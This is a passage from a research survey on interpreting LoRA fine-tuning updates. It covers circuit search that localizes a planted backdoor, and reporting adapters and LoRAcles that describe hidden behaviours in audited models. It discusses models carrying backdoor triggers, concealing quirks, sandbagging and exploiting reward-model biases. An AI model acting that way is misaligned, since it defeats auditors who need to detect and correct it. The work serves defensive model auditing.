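Masiak and colleagues applied the idea to adapters on nine layers of Gemma. The 500 poisoned examples updated only the first d of the 64 components in each of the 63 adapted matrices, while ordinary examples updated all 64 components. Ablating the first d components, the planted set, stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts for every value of d. The table shows how much of the circuit found by the search was in the planted set.

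| d | Planted components | Share of circuit in planted set | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 42% | 1.6% |
| 8, without routing | 504 | 11% | 12.5% |

The search does far better than chance, and results from the adapters without routing confirm that it has no built-in preference for the first few components. But at d = 2 and d = 1, more than half of a typical circuit consisted of components that no poisoned example had updated. So a component that learned nothing from the poisoned data can still belong to a circuit that passes both tests, perhaps because it supports the planted components or can replace them.

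Keeping the entire planted set and ablating the rest of the adapter properly reproduced the backdoor in only two of 11 adapters. In all 11, however, a smaller subset of the planted components did reproduce it. The planted set must therefore also include components that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is ablated.

All the planted adapters were TopKLoRA adapters, so the test doesn't show that the search would find a small circuit in a plain adapter if there were one.

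Gradient routing could in principle make ordinary fine-tuning easier to inspect by training a separate block of components on each kind of data. The trainer has to know which examples teach which behaviour, though absorption relaxes this requirement somewhat. Cloud and colleagues got good results in a small model with only some of the relevant data labelled. But someone who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data has no labels for it, and someone who downloads a finished adapter had no control over its training.

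### What the circuits leave unexplained

The search has a similar limitation, since building the pairs of prompts requires knowing the trigger. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is unrealistic in many cases. Their trigger was a fixed tag, which is easier to detect than a topic or a situation. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they expect cleaner circuits in larger models but have not tested this.

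The individual components also remain uninterpreted. We know that a few hundred of them together produce the hateful reply, but not which ones detect the tag, which carry the signal forward and which generate the words. Locating a behaviour in the adapter and showing that it can be removed is an advance over plain LoRA in its stored form, but it doesn't show that a typical TopKLoRA component has a clear meaning.

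### Starting from directions with known meanings

Other designs try to give an adapter's parts a meaning before training begins. SAILS, a method for teaching models to refuse harmful requests, takes its write directions from an SAE. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, describe the steps:

1. Run the model on safe and unsafe answers, and find the SAE features whose average activation differs most between them.
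2. Collect the directions that the SAE uses for these features.
3. Reduce them to a small set of perpendicular directions that captures most of their variation.
4. Use these as the starting columns of B, then train the adapter.

Gemma-2-9B trained this way reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points above full fine-tuning, while training only 0.19% as many parameters as the model has. The starting point therefore did not prevent the adapter from learning the task. The subspace as a whole has a known origin, but the adapter's individual components are still mixtures, because step 3 blends many SAE directions into each column. A column therefore can't take its label from any one feature. Training can also move the columns away from where they started, unless the user adds an optional penalty that keeps the model's activations close to the chosen subspace.

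The paper also gives a proof that the relevant subspace can be recovered much more accurately from SAE features than from the original activations. The proof compares the SAE method with one that uses a single direction, the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe answers. A single direction can't span a space with several dimensions, even if the features in that space don't overlap. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that entanglement is what limits plain LoRA.

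A more radical approach is to keep the directions fixed and train only their strengths. The LessWrong post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* starts from a 67-million-parameter language model whose weights have already been split into rank-one parts. One of these parts relates to German, and fine-tuning the single number that scales it was enough to destroy the model's ability to predict German text. This update is about as interpretable as an update can be, since it turns one labelled part up or down, and the part acts only to the extent that the input matches its read direction. However, the model can't learn anything for which it doesn't already have a part. The label is also only as good as the decomposition behind it, and the post presents the work as an early exploration.

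*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also combines LoRA with SAEs, but it uses LoRA to make a language model work better with an existing SAE. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse. Training LoRA adapters with the SAE in place reduced the resulting increase in loss by 30–55%. If the model's loss was 2.0 normally and 2.4 with the SAE inserted, the adapters would bring it down to between 2.18 and 2.28. This makes the SAE a more faithful stand-in for the model's activations, but the adapters are plain LoRA, and their components are no easier to interpret than those of other LoRA adapters.

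## Can a language model be trained to describe a weight update?

An inspector who wants to know what an adapter does may only need a correct description of the whole update, such as "it makes the model talk about basketball whenever the user gives a certain code", rather than an understanding of its components. Several groups have trained language models to write such descriptions. The training requires many updates whose effects are already known, but no theory of what a component means. Researchers can easily make such updates by choosing a behaviour and fine-tuning a model to have it.

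### Directions across many adapters

Work on image generators had already shown that a large collection of adapters can reveal things that a single adapter can't. For weights2weights, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) collected roughly 60,000 adapters, each trained on pictures of one person. They treated each adapter as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points vary most. Within the smaller space spanned by those directions, they found directions that visibly change the image, such as by adding a beard. The method can also sample new adapters and find the point that matches a given image, according to *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025).

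A made-up example shows why a collection of adapters helps. Suppose a beard shifts an adapter's weights by a fixed vector of length 1, while everything else about the person and the training run shifts them by an unrelated vector of length 10. In one adapter, the beard accounts for about 1% of the squared length, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. If we average 1,000 adapters of bearded people and subtract the average of 1,000 adapters of people without beards, the beard vector keeps its full length, but the unrelated vectors mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about 10 × √(2/1000) = 0.45. The difference has a cosine of about 0.91 with the beard direction. The beard direction spans all the adapted matrices, so it need not match any component of any adapter.

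Duszenko and Bielak released 100,000 rank-one adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on 4 to 15 photographs of one of 264 concepts, such as a breed of dog. They trained classifiers to predict which of ten general categories an adapter belonged to. A classifier trained on the raw weights of 1,000 adapters was right 16% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When trained on 50,000 adapters, it was right 93% of the time.

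The classifier may have detected the effect of the general category's name in the training prompts rather than the content of the photographs. Every prompt contained that name, and when layers were tested individually, the informative ones were the cross-attention layers, which bring the text prompt into the image. One of these alone gave 97% accuracy, whereas most layers that handle only the image were near chance. Predicting the 264 specific concepts, which the prompts did not name, would have been a better test. Five summary statistics of all the weights, such as their average and maximum, also gave 93% accuracy, so the categories probably differed in something as crude as how far training had moved the weights.

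A classifier is also limited to picking from a list written in advance, while a language model could in principle describe a change that isn't on any list.

### Training a model to report its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which runs a model with two adapters at once. One is the update under inspection, which stays frozen. The other is a reporting adapter, R, which makes the fine-tuned model answer a question q about its own fine-tuning. Given many updates ΔWᵢ with known answers yᵢ, training adjusts R to minimise the average of

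−log p(yᵢ | q, W₀ + ΔWᵢ + R).

All the updates share the same R, so if the model answers correctly for updates that were not used to train R, the answer must come from ΔWᵢ.

The main evaluation concerned hidden topics. Goel and colleagues made each labelled update in three steps:

1. Pick a topic, such as the American basketball league NBA, and have a language model answer questions as a fan of it.
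2. Train a rank-one adapter to give such answers only when the prompt opens with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432", and ordinary answers otherwise.
3. Label the adapter with its topic.

They made 4,760 of these updates, trained R on all but 100, and asked the remaining 100 models, with R applied, "What topic were you trained on?" In one baseline, the fine-tuned model answered the same question without R. In another, it answered 20 ordinary questions, and a separate language model guessed the topic from the answers. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns are for updates with a trigger that R was not trained on, an invisible character in the prompt.

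| Method | Secret code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

DIT did about as well as asking the model the 20 questions with the secret code in front, even though DIT never received the code. This is a strong result because someone testing the model without the code would see almost no sign of the hidden behavior.

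For the other evaluation, Goel and colleagues trained each adapter on 100 news stories that all expanded the same unstated headline, then asked for the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. It beat a baseline in which the model wrote a news story and another model summarised it, but partly because the summaries included extra details from the stories.

### What the reporting adapter could not do

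The reporting adapters worked only on the kind of update they had trained on:

| Training of R | Qwen3-4B, topics | Qwen3-4B, headlines | Gemma3-4B, topics | Gemma3-4B, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No reporting adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

So an adapter trained on headlines was about as useless for topics as no adapter, even after another model reformatted its answers correctly. The form of the update mattered much less. Reporting adapters trained on rank-one updates could also describe higher-rank updates. They worked on full fine-tunes too, very well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

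DIT also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained R to state the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to find than behaviours, though they admit their explanation is partly speculative. In their account, a model can name a behaviour by producing some of it, but to name a trigger it has to work backwards from the mechanism that checks for the code.

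In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make DIT less narrow by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of updates, including backdoors, harmful role play and rarely shown quirks. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, whose models have learned not to disclose their hidden behaviours, an investigator with the reporting adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

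Variety in the training set helped less with unfamiliar updates than with familiar ones. For Qwen3-14B, training on seven kinds of update instead of one raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new updates of the kinds used in the study. On the unfamiliar updates in AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, and adding more kinds did not improve it further.

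Shenoy and colleagues think the reporting adapter brings out knowledge that the fine-tuned model already has. A rank-one reporting adapter in a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 one in every layer, and even a constant vector added at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. If they are right, the adapter mostly puts the model in a state where it describes itself, and contains no general method for decoding weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters work on the weights or on the activations that the weights produce.

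### Giving the weights to a model as input

In 2026, *LoRAcles* introduced language models that take an adapter's weights and a question about the adapter as input, and answer the question without running the adapter.

The training is self-supervised, meaning that the labels come from the data itself. The researchers fit each training adapter to a small set of ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter alone. If one document is an article on managing asthma, a correct answer might mention inhalers and household dust. Nobody has to invent a behaviour for each adapter, so it is easy to make many of them. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000.

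The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, explains how the weights become input:

1. For each adapted matrix, find the 16 strongest singular directions of ΔW.
2. Keep only the side that lies in the residual stream. For query, key, value, gate and up matrices this is the input direction, and for attention-output and MLP-down matrices it is the output direction.
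3. Collect these into 16 × 48 layers × 7 matrices = 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers each.
4. Give the frozen base model a prompt with 5,376 placeholder tokens, and after an early layer add one vector to the activation at each placeholder, rescaled to the length of that activation.
5. Train a rank-256 adapter on the base model so that it answers the question correctly.

Using singular directions avoids the ambiguity of the stored factors, but the format discards other information. The rescaling in step 4 removes the singular values and keeps only their order. For a query matrix, the vectors are the main directions of ΔWᵀΔW, which is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. An adapter and its negative therefore give the LoRAcle identical input, although they affect the model differently. The LoRAcle also receives the input directions that a query matrix's update responds to, but not the output directions it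 writes. It may still infer some of the missing information from regularities in its training adapters. But its absence might help explain why, according to the card, the LoRAcle reliably recovers the subject of a fine-tune but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name.

### Does the answer depend on the weights?

A model trained to describe a weight update can learn to ignore the weights and guess, because many descriptions are plausible for any adapter. For example, *From LoRA to Language* trained several models to reconstruct skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks, from adapters that encode them. One model that took the weights as input recovered 22.7% of the key instructions when given the right adapter and 22.5% when given another skill's adapter, so its score came entirely from knowing what skill documents are usually like.

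The LoRAcle card reports a similar control on 181 adapters that the model was not trained on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token of the correct answer, and the last column shows it as a typical probability per token.

| Vectors in the placeholders | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random noise | 2.49 | 8% |
| From another adapter | 2.68 | 7% |

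The model does worse with another adapter's vectors than with noise because it bases its answer on what those vectors encode instead of making a general guess. The answers therefore depend on the content of the weights. The control does not show that the answers are accurate in detail, because knowing only the subject of the documents would make many words of the answer easier to predict. The 181 adapters also came from the same pool as the training adapters, so the control does not test adapters from outside that pool.

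In some other versions, this dependence did not develop at first. According to *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a LoRAcle for Olmo 3.1 could not tell one adapter from another until its developers doubled the strength at which they added the vectors. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes a first attempt, based on Qwen3-14B, that did no better with the right adapter than with a wrong one and identified none of the AuditBench behaviours. Changing how the training adapters scale with rank fixed the problem.

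### Results on AuditBench and subliminal learning

*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench in its abstract, and Shenoy and colleagues claim the same for their method. The available figures do not show which is better. For the repaired Qwen3-14B version, ceselder asked three questions twice about each of the 56 models. At least one of the six answers was right for 48.2% of the models, but only 13.1% of all answers were right. Shenoy and colleagues report 59%, but they used a different base model and an investigator that also chats with the target and makes ten guesses.

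For an inspector who gets a single answer, 13.1% is the more relevant figure. Six independent answers, each with a 13.1% chance of being right, would include a correct one 57% of the time, so repeated attempts account for much of the higher figure. Both figures are somewhat inflated because ceselder picked the training checkpoint with the highest AuditBench score. The scores also depend on the answer key, and looser descriptions of the behaviours raised them by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

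Training on more adapters seems to help. In runs described in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose from 4.8% with 2,500 adapters to 9.8% with 25,000, with a dip in between.

*LoRAcles* also claims to detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. One model that Minder and colleagues tested with their Activation Difference Lens had acquired its preference for cats this way, from lists of numbers. Detecting such traits would be valuable because reading the training data would not reveal them. The abstract further claims the first non-trivial success at naming semantic triggers (triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic of conversation). This is compatible with DIT's failure on three-digit codes, because a topic, unlike a random code, has a meaning and may correspond to a direction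 that the base model already uses.

### Invented and missing behaviours

Both kinds of system report behaviours that the model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their reporting adapter to models without the behaviours it had trained on, it still tended to report behaviours from its training set, most of all on the unmodified base model. In one test, it reported sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, in 33% of answers for two models that did sandbag and in 16% for AuditBench models that did not. A report of sandbagging is therefore some evidence of it, but a single report is not reliable.

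The mix of training examples also affects what a system reports. Including models trained to play harmless roles in the training data lowered the rate at which Shenoy and colleagues' adapters reported misaligned AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapters learned to expect benign behaviour.

*From LoRA to Language* shows this dependence most starkly. Its best method resembles DIT, with a small writing adapter on top of the adapted model. On adapters whose training had stored the text of a skill document, it recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with at most 1.5% when it was given a wrong adapter. But 39% of what it wrote had no support in the original document. On adapters that had learned only the behaviour and never the text, the same writing adapters recovered 1–2%. These behaviour-only adapters did carry the skill, since attaching one gave the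 model about half the benefit of having the document in its prompt. A writing adapter trained on 45 of them recovered only about 7%.

Behaviours that a description omits are harder to notice than ones it invents. *LoRAcles* reports that its models currently describe only the most salient changes. If an adapter teaches a model a lot about cooking and also contains a backdoor, the answer "this model learned about cooking" would be true but would mislead an inspector. DIT has a related problem, because a question about the topic of training assumes there was only one.

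Shenoy and colleagues tested a harder case, a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. Across 100 general questions, the model disclosed 16 of them with the reporting adapter and two without it. It never mentioned their shared aim of scoring well with reward models, so an inspector would not have learned why the model had these habits.

For reasons like these, Han and colleagues recommend using tools that analyse weights as aids, not as definitive judgements of a model's safety.

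### A description does not locate anything

Even a correct description doesn't identify which weights produce the behaviour. An inspector who learns that an adapter gives a model a hidden interest in basketball still doesn't know which components to remove, or whether removing them would damage something else. The system that writes the description is no easier to inspect. The LoRAcle for Qwen3-Coder is itself an adapter with about 214 million trained parameters, and nobody has explained how it turns singular directions into sentences.

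One could use such a system to search for the relevant parts of an update by deleting one component at a time and asking the system to describe the update again. A change in the description would only suggest that the deleted component matters, because the system might respond to a component that has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Other work trains language models to simulate the computation that a network's weights perform. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that models trained this way simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on new examples. Those transformers are far smaller than a model with billions of parameters, so the result may not carry over to a LoRA adapter on a model of that size.

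### Testing a description on the model

The natural reply to these doubts is that an inspector can check a description's predictions without knowing how the system produced the description. If the description mentions basketball, the inspector can look for basketball in the model's output. An invented behaviour will usually fail this check.

*From LoRA to Language* tested descriptions by giving the recovered documents to the base model as instructions and measuring how well it did on 323 tasks. For rank-64 adapters that had stored their document, the recovered text gave 85–91% of the improvement that the original document gave.

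However, a description can be useful even if it doesn't come from the adapter. For adapters that had learned only behaviour, the researchers had an AI agent play the household game ALFWorld with the base and adapted models, compare their actions and write instructions from the differences. These instructions raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%. Instructions from agents that had studied an adapter for a different task raised it to 52%, and the difference between the two results was within the margin of error, so a competent writer can guess most of what helps in the game without studying the right adapter.

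The researchers therefore trained adapters to produce arbitrary habits, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. Agents that studied these adapters stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Agents that saw only the base model or demonstrations never found either habit. This is much better evidence that the description came from the adapter, because nobody would guess the habit. Yet the instructions almost never made the base model follow the habit, and even an explicit statement of the rule worked in only 3% of games for one habit and 19% for the other. A correct description can therefore fail a test that requires another model to follow it, so it is safer to test the description against the adapted model's behaviour.

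That test works best for behaviours that appear often. DIT can identify a backdoor's topic but not its trigger, so an inspector who tries ordinary prompts will probably see no mention of basketball, whether the description is right or invented. The description still narrows the search to inputs that make the model mention basketball, and Goel and colleagues suggest combining their method with automated search. Finding such an input would confirm the description, but the backdoor may still be there if the search finds nothing.
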